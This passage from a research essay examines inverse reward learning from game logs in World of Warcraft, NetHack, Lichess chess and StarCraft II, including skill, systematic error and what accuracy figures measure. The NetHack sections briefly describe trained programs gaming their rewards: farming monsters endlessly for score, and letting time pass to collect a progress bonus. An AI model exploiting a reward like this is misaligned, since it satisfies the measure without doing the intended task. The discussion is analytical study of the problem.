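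Wang and colleagues say that the slack covers mistakes and random play, but it can do so only for minority choices. Suppose the log has seven of these dungeon choices and three choices of another kind, which are optimal only if w is at least 2/3. If the slack grows at the same rate for both kinds, the program sets w to 1/3 and treats the three as mistakes. If the counts are reversed, it sets w to 2/3 and treats the dungeon choices as mistakes. So if most players make the same error, the program fits the weights to that error and treats the better choices of the other players as mistakes.

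The program also discards some of the information in how often people choose each option. It gives the same answer whether the player goes to the quest area on one evening in a thousand or on half of them, because setting w to exactly 1/3 makes the two zones equally good and no choice needs any slack. The softmax choice model would distinguish these cases.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge the main problem when they discuss prediction errors. A player might spend hundreds of hours on solo quests without levelling up quickly, either because he enjoys repeating them or because he doesn't know a faster way. Their method has trouble distinguishing the two, and they leave differences in skill to future work. They defend the assumption of optimal play by pointing out that the model includes several motives. I think the extra motives make the problem worse, since each one gives the program another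 way to fit a mistake as a preference. The problem is a practical case of Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how well they plan.

### Do low-level players care more about advancement?

Characters below level 50 had a larger advancement weight than those at level 50 or above. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a stronger motivation to advance, but there are other explanations.

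Some low-level characters belong to experienced players who are starting again and know which zones give levels fastest. Their choices therefore fit a high advancement weight better than those of a beginner who is just as keen to advance. Low-level characters also have fewer places to go because, as Pittman and GauthierDickey point out, designers tailor zones to particular levels. A new player who wants to join a raid, a difficult fight for a large group, can't show this by going to one.

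Players at the maximum level can't gain more levels in any zone, so the measure of advancement is zero everywhere and their choices contain no information about how much they want to advance. Suznjevic and Matijasevic explain that these players can improve only by getting better equipment, first from dungeons and then from raids. Someone who raids every week for stronger armour is advancing in the ordinary sense, but Wang and colleagues count the raids as teamwork.

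The same problem affects Wang and colleagues' account of how motives changed over time. In November 2008, the expansion *Wrath of the Lich King* raised the maximum level from 70 to 80, and the inferred weight on advancement rose sharply. They describe this as an increase in motivation, but players at level 70 may have wanted to advance all along and been unable to until the expansion. An inferred reward is supposed to remain valid when the environment changes, but these weights changed with the game's rules.

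They also found that the teamwork weight fell whenever the advancement weight rose. They suggest that players who spend more time levelling have less time for group tasks, but the pattern may be partly due to the weights having to sum to 1.

Cilan and Özgövde (2026), in *UBCL*, nevertheless cite the finding that groups of players want different things as evidence that those groups have distinct reward structures, and they don't mention the problem of skill.

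### What the choice of features decides in advance

Wang and colleagues report that guild members care more about relationships than players without a guild do. But they measure relationship by time in the current guild, so a player without one scores zero by definition, even if she spent every evening with the same three friends.

Relationship and escapism together receive a third of the total weight, although the choice of zone has little direct effect on either. A character builds up time in its guild wherever it goes, and a session gets longer in any zone. The linear program tends to put weight on motives that the player's choices don't affect. If every zone had exactly the same relationship value, putting all the weight on relationship would make every choice optimal and reduce the slack to zero. Relationship's actual weight was 0.21, so the neural network's estimates must have differed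 between zones. Those differences could be real, for example if raiding keeps people in their guilds, or they could be estimation errors.

The weights also depend on the units. Competition is a count of visits, while advancement is a ratio of speeds. If Wang and colleagues had counted visits in pairs, the competition weight would have to double to describe the same preferences. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 would then raise competition from 10% to about 18% and lower advancement from 40% to about 37%. Saying that advancement makes up 40% of players' motivation therefore has no clear meaning without the units.

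Suznjevic and Matijasevic independently checked whether players' motives match their activities. They gave Yee's questionnaire to 104 World of Warcraft players and logged what the players did, to the nearest second. For each motive, they checked whether players with very high scores spent more time than average on the matching activity, and players with very low scores less. The prediction held for 77% of these players when teamwork was matched with raids, but for only 17% when it was matched with dungeons. They suggest that dungeons become so easy for well-equipped characters that teamwork is no longer needed.

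The competition motive had no clear relationship with fighting other players. Only 42% of the high and low scorers matched the prediction, although the correlation across all 104 players was weakly positive, at 0.21. Suznjevic and Matijasevic didn't test escapism, because people can escape their problems through any activity in the game.

The sample was small, the players were young and mostly at the maximum level, and most correlations were weak. The study can't show which features would be correct, but it does give a reason to doubt features that count a dungeon visit as teamwork in the same way as a raid.

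### What the accuracy figures measure

Wang and colleagues also tested how often their model predicted the next zone correctly.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Five motives with the inferred weights | 56.5% |
| The same, with small random changes to the weights | 52.5% |
| Large-margin Q-learning, which fits values directly to the players' choices | 47.2% |
| Advancement only | 45.9% |
| Supervised imitation | 31.0% |
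| Five motives, with a linear model in place of the neural network | 29.5% |

The number of zones open to a player ranges from a few to over a hundred, depending on level, so 56.5% is much better than guessing. A harder baseline to beat would be predicting that players stay where they are, but Wang and colleagues don't report its accuracy. Pittman and GauthierDickey found that over 40% of players visited only one zone while playing, and this prediction would be right throughout such a session.

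The comparison with imitation doesn't show that motives help either. The imitator was a support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of classifier than the neural network Wang and colleagues used in their own method. When they replaced that network with a linear model, their five-motive method did slightly worse than the imitator, so the network may account for most of the 25-point lead. Behavioural cloning with the same kind of network would have been a fairer comparison.

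The gain over advancement alone is more interesting, because it suggests levelling doesn't explain everything players do. But the competition and teamwork measures count visits to particular kinds of zone, so they could help predict the next zone just because players habitually return to the same kinds of zone.

Even a perfect prediction score would not validate the reward weights, because it measures only how well the learned policy matches the player's behavior. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.2 on advancement predicts every dungeon visit, whether the player likes company or doesn't know where to level up.

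One way to test the weights is to ask the players about their motives. Yee, Ducheneaut and Nelson (2012), in *Online gaming motivations scale*, developed a questionnaire with 2,072 participants in the United States and 645 in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and compared the answers with behaviour in the game. This would be hard to do for the World of Warcraft log, because Lee and colleagues replaced the characters' names with random numbers to protect privacy. Another way would be to fit the weights to play before the 2008 expansion and use them to predict play after it, but Wang and colleagues fitted new weights instead.

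### Starting from experts

When players behave oddly, ignorance is a less likely explanation if they are experts. In *Learning Policies for First Person Shooter Games Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Tastan and Sukthankar inferred combat rewards from 45 minutes of play by an expert at the shooting game Unreal Tournament. They remark that people will chase an opponent just for the thrill, even when their own health is dangerously low. An expert who does this probably knows the risk, while a beginner may not have looked at the health bar.

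Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scouting by Reward*, apply a similar idea to recruitment for professional gaming teams. They learned a separate reward surrogate for each of five professionals at the team shooting game Counter-Strike 2. For each professional, one neural network tries to imitate his play. Another, the discriminator, estimates the probability D(s, a) that an action came from the professional rather than the imitator. The reward for the action is

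−log(1 − D(s, a))

This gives 0.11 when D is 0.1, 0.69 when D is 0.5 and 2.30 when D is 0.9. A candidate's score is the average reward over a clip of his play.

Yan and colleagues tested whether the surrogates could identify which of the five professionals was playing in 50 anonymous clips. The surrogates were right 84% of the time, compared with 57% for four professional analysts and 20% for guessing. The analysts were better at judging degrees of similarity. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.52 with the reference ratings, compared with 0.45 for the surrogates. The test covered only one map, and the researchers couldn't remove every decorated weapon or glove that might have identified a player.

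The surrogate measures resemblance to the professional, not what he wants. If the imitator became perfect, the optimal discriminator would output D = 0.5 for everything the professional does. All his actions would then earn the same reward, although his preferences hadn't changed.

Starting from experts also doesn't remove the influence of skill from the result. A professional with very fast reactions can sensibly take fights that a slower one should avoid, so the two may play differently even if they want the same thing. An amateur who shares a star's preferences but aims more slowly may get a low score. This does little harm in recruitment, because the club wants someone who plays like its star, whatever the star's motives.

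## NetHack: 1.5 million games by players of mixed ability

Unlike World of Warcraft, NetHack has a final result against which to check an inferred motive. It is a dungeon game from 1987 that shows everything as text characters. To win, the player must fight down through more than 50 levels, take the Amulet of Yendor and carry it back out, which players call ascending. The game builds a new dungeon each time, and death is permanent, so one mistake can end a game that has lasted for days.

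Many people play on a public server, nethack.alt.org, which opened in 2001 and has recordings going back to 2009. The game runs on the server, and the player's computer only displays the text that the server sends. To record a game, the server saves this text and the time of each update. The recording contains everything the player saw but none of the keys they pressed.

Hambro and colleagues turned these files into a dataset of 1,511,228 games by 48,454 people. It contains almost 10 billion transitions from one screen to the next and takes up 229 GB when compressed.

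### Most games end early

The median score is 836, but a few games with very high scores raise the mean to 127,218. NetHack classes anyone below 2,000 points as a beginner, so a typical game ends at beginner level.

Game length is skewed too. The median game has 1,724 transitions, but the mean is about 6,500, so the shorter half of the games can supply at most 13% of all transitions. Only 2.06% of games reached Gehennom, the lower part of the dungeon, so nearly all the data on later play comes from about one game in fifty. The player got the Amulet in 1.60% of games and won about 22,000 games, or 1.46%.

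The players in that fiftieth are also unusually good. Of the games in which someone got the Amulet, 91% ended in a win. Early situations come from players of all abilities, but late ones come mostly from very good players. A learner that assumed a single rationality parameter would infer from the erratic early choices that early decisions matter little, although early mistakes end most games.

The result also depends on how the learner samples the log. A learner that picks games at random will draw one that scored 836 or less about half the time. Picking transitions at random favors longer games, because the shorter half of the games contains at most 13% of the transitions. Hambro and colleagues consider this skew partly an advantage, because most transitions come from long games with medium to high scores, but a method that gives every game equal weight doesn't benefit from it.

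For comparison, they recorded 109,545 games by AutoAscend, a program with hand-written rules that won a NetHack competition in 2021.

| | Human players | AutoAscend |
|---|---|---|
| Median score | 836 | 5,422 |
| Mean score | 127,218 | 10,105 |
| Median length in game turns | 3,766 | 20,414 |
| Finished Sokoban, an optional set of puzzles | 5.93% | 0.17% |
| Won | 1.46% | 0% |

AutoAscend ranks just within the top 15% of human players by mean score and the top 7% by median score. People who tried the game a few times and left inflate these ranks. Among players who had scored above beginner level at least once, the program is only in the top 33% by mean score. It still outscores most people on the server, yet it never comes close to winning. A researcher who kept only the better half of the players would still have a log made up largely of games by people who can't win.

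### What the recordings leave out

Players use different terminals, screen sizes and symbols, so some recordings show odd characters, and the software crops screens that are too large. The server doesn't link its recordings to its list of results. Hambro and colleagues matched the two by player name and time, then checked the score and turn count on the final screens. About 90% of games matched, up to 5% didn't, and the rest were unclear. A researcher who sorts games by final score will therefore have the wrong score for some of them.

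Some of what players know comes from outside the game, mainly from the NetHack Wiki. For example, hitting a floating eye with a sword usually paralyses the attacker, often fatally. Players who have read this leave the eye alone, while others attack it. Both groups see the same screen, so a learner that doesn't account for the wiki may infer that the attackers don't mind being paralysed.

As in other free logs, people also play for fun or discovery. Some set themselves extra challenges, such as never wearing armour, and roughly 600 games in the log were won that way. The results list shows which challenges each game satisfied, but this is poor evidence of what the player intended. By that list, 32% of characters were vegetarians and 21% never ate anything. Most of the characters that never ate probably died before they needed a meal.

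Hambro and colleagues removed some games in which the player obviously had an aim other than winning. They dropped games that the player left within ten turns, because some players restart until they get a good starting character. They also dropped one game that lasted so long that the turn counter overflowed and became negative, because they doubted that the player was trying to win. These cases were easy to spot, but both filters would keep a game in which the player spent two hours collecting items for fun.

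### Guessing which keys people pressed

To clone players whose keys are missing, a researcher first needs an inverse dynamics model, which estimates

P(a | s, s′)

the probability that the player took action a, given the screen before it, s, and the screen after it, s′. A program first plays the game itself, so its keys are known, and the model learns from these examples. If the character is one square further left on the second screen, the player probably pressed the key for moving left. The model then fills in the missing keys in the human log, and a clone learns from the result.

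Some keypresses change nothing on the screen, such as an attempt to walk into a wall. Others produce several screens, as when a magic wand fires a beam across the room, and the human recordings don't mark where one action ends and the next begins. The choice of training games matters even more. Hambro and colleagues trained their model on games played by a program that pressed keys at random. Such a program reaches very little of NetHack, so the model had to guess skilled players' actions in situations its training data hardly covered. Researchers working with Minecraft videos instead had people supply the actions for a small set of recordings.

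Hambro and colleagues then trained several players and measured their average scores. Reinforcement learning here means learning by trial and error, with increases in the game score as the reward. These are the corrected scores, because a bug inflated those first published.

| Training method | With human recordings | With AutoAscend's recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 5.4 | 554 |
| Reinforcement learning, pulled towards a finished clone | 245 | 962 |
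| Reinforcement learning and cloning together | 884 | 1,282 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 868 | 868 |

The clone of the human players scored 5.4 points, while random key presses scored zero. Training a learning program to stay close to this clone reduced its score from 868 to 245. Training it on its own games and the human recordings together gave 884, but scores varied between runs by far more than the 16-point gain over 868. Hambro and colleagues still found that the recordings made training more stable.

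We can't tell from this comparison whether the human players' weaker play is to blame, because AutoAscend's recordings also include the exact keys, have clean screens and come from a single player with consistent habits. To isolate the effect of skill, someone would have to hide AutoAscend's keys and guess them in the same way as for the human games, or record the keys of human players.

### A reward learned from elapsed time

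A reward that depends only on situations can be learned without knowing which keys the players pressed. Bruce, Anand and colleagues (2023) learned one in *Learning About Progress From Experts* by estimating how much time separates two screens. They reasoned that a good player's later situations are usually better than the earlier ones, so a program that reaches a situation that typically comes later has made progress.

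They took pairs of screens from the same game, one at step i and one at step j, and trained a neural network to predict

sign(j − i) · log(1 + |j − i|)

The sign is positive if the second screen came later and negative if it came earlier. The logarithm turns a gap of 8 steps into 2.2 and a gap of 10,000 into 9.2, which stops long gaps from dominating.

The network can't predict the exact gap, so it learns an average over similar pairs. If a player walks back and forth between two rooms, each room comes first about equally often, so the positive and negative values cancel and the prediction is near zero. Dungeon level 5 nearly always comes after level 2, so the prediction for that pair is large. The network therefore picks out whatever tends to change in one direction during a game. In practice, it responded to newly explored squares, deeper levels, gold, better armour and the game's own score.

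While a program plays, the method compares the current screen with the one eight steps earlier, converts the network's prediction back into steps, and adds 0.01 times that number to the reward. If the current screen looks like one that experts reach 200 steps after the earlier one, the bonus is 2. Comparing the current screen with the start of the game worked much worse, because there are too many routes between distant situations. Only about 55% of the trained network's predictions were within half of the true gap.

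NetHack can display the number of turns so far, which nearly made the method fail. A network given this number predicts elapsed time mostly from it rather than from the dungeon, so a program can earn its bonus by pressing any keys that let time pass. Bruce and colleagues removed the number from the screen, but they point out that in other tasks such a clue may be harder to find and remove.

The programs attempted seven early-game tasks, such as finding the Oracle, a character who lives four to eight levels below the start. Each program received the task's own reward plus the progress bonus. The method did about as well as its competitors on tasks with frequent rewards, and it succeeded on four tasks with rare rewards where the competitors earned nothing. As a rough guide to the difficulty, an intermediate human player found the Oracle in 48% of 170 games.

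These results show that the learned reward helps guide exploration, but not that it describes what the players wanted, because the task's own reward still defined success. The trained programs also took more risks than people and pursued progress more aggressively than the experts in the recordings. Careful players give up some speed to stay alive, and the progress bonus doesn't account for that preference.

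### Which games the method learned from

These recordings came from the same public server, but almost none came from ordinary players. Bruce and colleagues ranked people by a score that gives one point for a player's first win with each type of character, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on, so four wins with a Valkyrie earn 2.08 points and one win with each of four types earns 4. They kept only the ten highest-ranked people, because they expected the large amount of deliberately bad play on the server to harm any method that learned from it. This left 16,478 sessions with 184 million transitions.

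Bruce and colleagues also tried groups ranging from the single best player to the best hundred. The top ten worked best for finding the Oracle, even though the top hundred supplied three times as many transitions. Bruce and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage, because the top ten's games had the largest share of play on the early levels, where the tasks took place. Logs of expert play can therefore have too little data on the beginning of the game. The comparison is not good evidence that weaker players make the reward worse, since the hundredth-best player on a server with tens of thousands of users is still an expert.

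The paper's only test with weak demonstrations used a simulated player, which crossed an empty grid of 200 by 200 squares by making the best move 2.5% of the time and a random move otherwise. The progress model still pointed towards the goal, and a program trained with it found much more direct routes than the player had taken. The random moves cancel out, leaving the slight tendency to move towards the goal. Real beginners also make systematic errors, which don't cancel out.

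### Why elapsed time misleads in a novice's game

Hunger is an example of such an error. NetHack characters starve if they don't eat, and an expert who sees the hunger warning finds food. Hungry and well-fed screens therefore alternate in the expert's games, and the predictions roughly cancel. Suppose a novice ignores the warning and starves. In his games, hungry screens always come after well-fed ones. If they come 100 steps later on average, the model predicts 100, and a program that lets its character go hungry earns a bonus of about 1. Low health has the same effect in the games of players who never recover from a bad fight.

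Some evidence from bots suggests that weak players often starve. Vladislav Kurenkov, who leads a community of NetHack researchers, said in a 2026 interview with Kommersant, *Открытый код — то, что остается после закрытого ИИ*, that hunger was the second most common cause of death for their bots. The bots had failed to plan for food thousands of turns earlier.

Slow play also distorts the reward, since the bonus for a change depends on how long players took to make it. If novices need 2,000 steps to find a staircase that experts find in 200, a model trained on novice games gives a bonus about ten times as large as one trained on expert games. The changes that take beginners longest would earn the largest bonuses, whether or not they help anyone win.

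These are predictions from how the method works, since Bruce and colleagues didn't train it on novices. The later *TimeRewarder* (2025) also learns from the time between video frames and rewards a program for reducing its estimated distance from the goal, and it relies on expert videos for the same reason. Both methods depend on the assumption that people in the recordings get closer to what they want as time passes. This is reasonable for someone who wins regularly, but it fails for most of the games on the server.

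### Score is not the same as winning

The results list gives a final score for every game, so a researcher might use the score as the reward instead of inferring one. Hambro and colleagues did this in their experiments. They accept that score only roughly matches success, and note that some players try to win with as low a score as possible.

Among beginners, score matches progress fairly well, because it rises when a player kills monsters, finds gold and goes deeper. The match gets worse as players improve. According to *BALROG* (2024), a set of game tests for language models, winning scores range from a few hundred thousand points to several million. A reward based on score would therefore treat one win as many times better than another, even though both players achieved the same thing.

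The larger problem appears when a program maximizes the score. The ICLR blog post *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* explains that new monsters keep appearing on every level, so a program can collect points indefinitely by staying on the easy levels and killing monsters there. Many programs trained on score do this. A perfect score-maximizer would never win, because winning ends the game and there are always more points to collect. Skilled humans often avoid killing, since a more experienced character attracts more dangerous monsters.

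*BALROG* uses Hambro and colleagues' log to calculate a different measure. For each dungeon level and each experience level, it calculates the proportion of human players who won after reaching that level. A program's progress is the higher of its two values, with the start of the game set to 0% and a win to 100%. Weak players' failed games are useful here because without them every level would appear to lead to a win.

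The measure depends on how those players reached a level. Most people on level 10 had fought their way down and collected equipment, while a reckless program that runs down the stairs gets the same credit but is less likely to survive. The measure also changes too rarely for a program to learn from it as a reward, according to a post on ICLR Blogposts. The post suggests rewarding each newly seen square instead and adding a bonus for winning. A dungeon has a limited number of squares, so a program can't collect that reward forever. People wrote this rule from their knowledge of the game rather than inferring it from the log.

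### Programs in 2025 and 2026

Most language models still play badly by *BALROG*'s measure. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) tested 14 of them without extra training in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*. The models averaged 0.69% progress when they chose individual game commands and 1.98% when they could use 78 ready-made routines for tasks such as exploring a level or fighting. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, reached dungeon level 4 in 84% of its games with the routines and in 3% without them.

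In *An LLM Beat NetHack*, Kenny (2026) reports that a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, won the game on 21 September 2026, on its third attempt and after 37,140 turns. Kenny believes this is the first recorded win by a language model, and links to the public server's record of the game. One win in three attempts with one type of character, a dwarven Valkyrie, doesn't show how reliably the model can win. Astra wrote its own software for playing and could consult outside material, including the game's source code, so it didn't have to work out from other people's games what counts as winning.

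## Rated chess and StarCraft II games: logs that record skill

Rated games come with an estimate of each player's skill, which a researcher using NetHack recordings has to work out from other games. In chess, the rules also set each player's goal, and computers can evaluate almost any move well enough to measure how bad a mistake was. Researchers can therefore check whether people make mistakes in the way that reward inference assumes.

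### Ratings and the Lichess archive

A player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, by more when the result is a surprise. In the Elo system, a player rated D points above her opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91. White's lead of 236 points in the game from 2012 gives 0.80. The formula has the same shape as the softmax choice model with two options, but it predicts who wins instead of which move someone picks. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, point out how well this single number predicts results, and use it as an approximate measure of skill.

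The public Lichess archive held 7,949,495,674 rated games of standard chess by the end of June 2026. It has 121,332 games from its first month, January 2013, and over 86 million from June 2026. The files take up 2.51 TB compressed and about seven times as much unpacked. Each game lists both players' Glicko-2 ratings, and since April 2017 the files also give the time left on the clock after each move.

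The archive also includes 28.8 million games of Chess960, which shuffles the back-rank pieces, and 36.6 million of antichess, where players try to lose all their pieces. A researcher could use the Chess960 games to test whether a reward learned from ordinary chess still works from new starting positions. Antichess players have a different, known goal, so their games could help show whether a model of how people plan still holds when the goal changes.

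### What counts as a mistake

Reward inference normally has to estimate the values of actions from people's choices, but in chess a program can supply these values. About 6% of the archive's games, or nearly 480 million, include evaluations by Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. An evaluation of +1 means that White has an advantage worth roughly one pawn.

In a sample game on the archive's page, White's thirteenth move was a mistake that lowered the evaluation from −0.12 to −4.14, or by about four pawns. White had two seconds left. Black's reply was also a mistake and gave back about a pawn and a half, but White then ran out of time and lost.

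When the values are known, β itself can be estimated from a player's choices, rather than only its product with the gap in value. A player with β = 1 should pick the better of two moves 73% of the time when the gap is one pawn and 95% of the time when it is three. If a player's actual rates are 73% and 60%, no single β fits both. Regan and Haworth took this general approach in 2011, when they fitted skill parameters to players' moves using a chess program's evaluations.

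The evaluations aren't perfect. Anderson and colleagues note that a program may rate one move above another even though both lead to the same result. For example, a player with an easily won game may give back a pawn to simplify it, which lowers the evaluation without putting the win at risk.

Anderson and colleagues avoided this problem by studying positions with at most six pieces, kings and pawns included. Computers have solved all of these positions by working backwards from the end of the game, and the resulting tables give the outcome with perfect play. A move is a blunder if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They collected 24.6 million decisions made in these positions by amateurs on the Free Internet Chess Server and 880,000 from international tournaments. They left out positions that were already lost, since no move can make those worse.

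A position's difficulty predicted blunders significantly better than the player's rating or the time available. One simple measure of difficulty is how many of the legal moves are blunders. Among positions with the same number of legal moves, players generally blundered more often when more of those moves were blunders.

Random error alone would produce this pattern. Suppose a position has 20 legal moves, the good moves are equally good, the blunders are equally bad, and β times the difference in value between a good move and a blunder is 3. The softmax formula then gives a blunder rate of 0.3% if one move is a blunder and 49% if 19 are. A much better player, for whom β times this difference is 4, would still blunder 26% of the time in the position with 19 blunders. A high blunder rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that players misunderstand the position.

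But in some positions, stronger players err more often than weaker ones. Random error can't explain this if greater skill means a higher β, because a higher β always makes the best move more likely. The stronger players may be following a rule that usually works but fails in these positions. Adding their games to a log would then worsen the inferred value of the right move.

### Errors that players of the same strength share

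The Maia programs, which predict human moves, give broader evidence of systematic error. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced nine, covering ratings from 1100 to 1900, each trained on games by players of about the same rating. They are behavioural clones and don't infer a reward.

Players' favourite moves differ by rating. If weak players made only random errors, the best move would still be their most common choice in each position, though by a smaller margin than among experts, and a program that always guessed the best move would predict their moves as well as any program could. But no version of Stockfish or Leela, another strong chess program, predicted more than 46% of the moves at any rating tested, while every Maia model predicted at least 46% at every rating from 1100 to 1900. Each Maia model was most accurate near the rating it was trained on.

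Beginners and experts may prefer different openings without either making a mistake. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) provide a clearer test in *Playing Dumb*. They used Maia-2, a later program that takes the player's rating as an input, so they could change the rating while keeping the position the same. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. They then collected more than a million positions where the program's top prediction is a blunder for the weakest players, but switches to the best move at some higher rating and doesn't switch back.

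In these positions, Maia-2's top prediction was the best move only 14% of the time for players rated below 1200, 62% for those between 1400 and 1599, and 89% for those between 1800 and 1999. If the predictions are right, the novices' most common move is wrong in most of these positions, as it was in the earlier trap example. Jiao and colleagues selected the positions because they show this change with rating, so the figures don't measure how common such positions are. The figures also come from a program's predictions, not a direct count of human moves.

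*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) lists some biases that lead people to miss good moves. People tend to prefer advancing to retreating and the centre of the board to its edges. They also follow rules taught in chess clubs and favour captures and checks over quieter moves. The original Maia favoured captures and checks more than Leela did, but it didn't avoid backward moves more. A reward learner that doesn't account for the preference for captures might infer that people enjoy capturing pieces for its own sake.

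*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, the newest version, which was trained on fast Lichess games from January 2023 to July 2025. It predicted 57.1% of human moves in a test where Maia-2 predicted 52.0% and the original Maia models 51.6%. The remaining 43% doesn't measure random error, because two players may have good but different reasons for their moves, and a better program might predict more of those moves.

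Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3 predicts moves substantially better when it is also given the previous seven positions. Players may be continuing plans that they would not have started from the current position. That would conflict with the assumption, made in most reward inference, that a person's choice depends only on the current situation. Earlier moves could also help the program recognize a particular player's habits.

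### The same player with less time

A rating gives one number for a player's skill, but players play worse when they run short of time. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) measured this with Stockfish. The average human move lost 0.60 pawns when the player had over half of the starting time left, and 1.36 pawns when less than 5% remained.

Part of this difference could come from the positions, since players usually run short of time later in the game. To separate the two causes, Dziwniel and Lu trained one program that takes the clock time as input and a similar one that doesn't. They then gave the first program the same positions with false clock times. The table shows the blunder rates in positions where the human player had less than 5% of the starting time left.

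| Who chose the move | Blunder rate |
|---|---|
| Human players | 11.6% |
| Program that sees the real clock | 11.4% |
| The same program with a false clock showing plenty of time | 9.0% |
| Program that never sees the clock | 9.5% |

With the false clock, the program made about a fifth fewer blunders in the same positions. This is strong evidence that the program learned an effect of time pressure, but weaker evidence about people, since nobody gave the human players more time in those positions.

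The program without a clock played slightly too weakly when players had plenty of time and too strongly when they had little. A reward learner that gives each player a single β would make a similar error, as in the earlier example of the player short of time in the endgame.

In their work on Maia, Monroe and colleagues handled this by dropping every move after a player first had less than 30 seconds left. This makes the remaining moves more consistent but removes evidence about fast endgames. The solution doesn't work for learning rewards in tasks where people are always short of time.

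### A program that outplays the players it copied

If weak players made only random errors, a program could learn to play well just from their games. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested how far this works by training programs on Lichess games from January to October 2023. They kept only games by players rated up to 1000 for one program, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. Each program learned to predict the next character in a written list of moves. Its input didn't include the board or any information about ratings.

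The result depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the program favours more probable moves. At a temperature of 1, if it predicts that players choose a move 30% of the time, it plays that move 30% of the time. Near zero, it almost always plays the most probable move.

Zhang and colleagues played 300 games with each program against three levels of Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the programs trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached ratings of around 1500. The program trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not rise above 1500.

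They prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, the improvement is impossible at a temperature of 1. A program that perfectly copies a mixture of players gets the average of their results, which can't be higher than the best player's result. But at a low temperature, the program takes something like a majority vote in each position. Suppose a player chooses at random among 30 legal moves nine times out of ten, and otherwise plays the best move. He plays the best move 13% of the time and each of the others 3% of the time, so a program that always copies his most common move will always play the best one.

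This also works for a group of players with different strengths. If one player understands endgames and another understands attacks, and both otherwise choose at random, the best move is the most common one in both kinds of position, so the program can outplay both players.

A majority vote can't correct an error that most players share. At a temperature of 1, a clone of the novices in the earlier example avoids the trap 30% of the time, as they do. Lowering the temperature to near zero makes the clone worse than the novices, because it then falls for the trap every time. If Maia-2 predicts the weakest players correctly, a low-temperature clone of them would also blunder in the positions that Jiao and colleagues collected.

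This probably explains why the third program didn't improve. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy player rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a noisy player rated 2000. In common positions, moves varied most in the 1000 data, less in the 1300 data, and least in the 1500 data. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because varied moves can also contain shared errors, and most middlegame positions occur only once in the log.

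The improvement came mainly from a small number of positions. In games by the program trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by over 5 points in some positions. The program's moves matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. The other moves weren't necessarily bad, since a position can have several good ones.

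Part of the program's lead over the players may also come from its speed rather than from averaging their choices. Human ratings reflect mistakes made in time trouble and games lost on the clock, and a program that answers quickly avoids both.

The experiment didn't infer a reward, but it is relevant to methods that do. If a learner fits softmax values to the choices in a single position, the most common move gets the highest value, so a program that maximizes those values will make the same move as the low-temperature clone. Reward inference can do better if it carries information, such as the value of a lost rook, from one position to another, but it needs evidence about that value from positions where most players choose well.

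Jiao and colleagues found another way to get stronger play from a program that imitates weak players. Even when Maia-2 imitated a weak player, its internal calculations contained information about features such as threatened pieces. Simple classifiers detected 172 such features with about 96% accuracy, which hardly changed with the rating. Retraining only the program's last layer raised its best-move accuracy for players below 1200 from 14.4% to 82.8% in the selected positions. But this required the right moves as training data, and the weak players' games don't identify them. The result also doesn't show that the weak players noticed the threats.

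### How far ahead a player looks

Shared errors are easier to interpret if the learner has some idea of what causes them. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, assume that people stop planning too early. The usual softmax choice model calculates the value of each move with unlimited planning and then adds noise. Their model instead gives each person a planning budget, which limits how many steps a planning program can run before it chooses. The learner infers this budget together with the person's goal. In outline, the probability of a move is

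P(a | s) = Σ P(k) · P(a | s, goal, k)

where k is the budget, and the sum runs over all the budgets a person might have.

In the trap, a player with a budget of one move sees a free pawn, so the trap looks better by 1. A player with a larger budget also sees the later loss, so the quiet move looks better by 1. With β = 1, short-sighted players choose the quiet move 27% of the time and far-sighted players choose it 73% of the time. The observed 30% fits if short-sighted players made about 93% of the choices. The learner can infer that everyone wants to keep their pieces but few looked far enough ahead.

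A single position still can't rule out that these players enjoy complications, but more positions help if a planning limit produces a pattern in their mistakes. Someone who avoids every trap that works within two moves, but falls for those that take four, probably isn't looking for complications. This inference assumes that people have a planning limit, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this kind of assumption is unavoidable.

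Jacob and colleagues tested the model on people's routes, language use and chess games. It predicted behaviour at least as well as the softmax choice model, and the inferred budgets correlated with measures of skill and task difficulty. The route and language tests involved inferring what people were trying to reach or say. The chess test involved predicting the next move, so it doesn't show that the method can recover an unknown goal from a chess log.

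A planning limit also leaves out much of how people choose moves. In the original Maia work, adding a search through future moves made predictions of human moves worse. That search came from a program designed to play well, so it may examine very different moves from the ones a person considers. A realistic limit would need to cover which moves people consider as well as how far ahead they look.

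### StarCraft II: choosing whose games to copy

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players collect resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time. Players have ratings, so a researcher can select the stronger ones. DeepMind's program AlphaStar learned partly from human replays filtered by player rating, as did the later research project AlphaStar Unplugged.

Such a filter removes many of the errors that weak players share but leaves those that strong players share. It also removes the situations that weak players get into. If strong players almost never run out of workers to collect resources, their games give a program few examples of how to recover. A researcher could keep weaker players' games for these situations and give their choices less weight, but would then need a good model of their mistakes.

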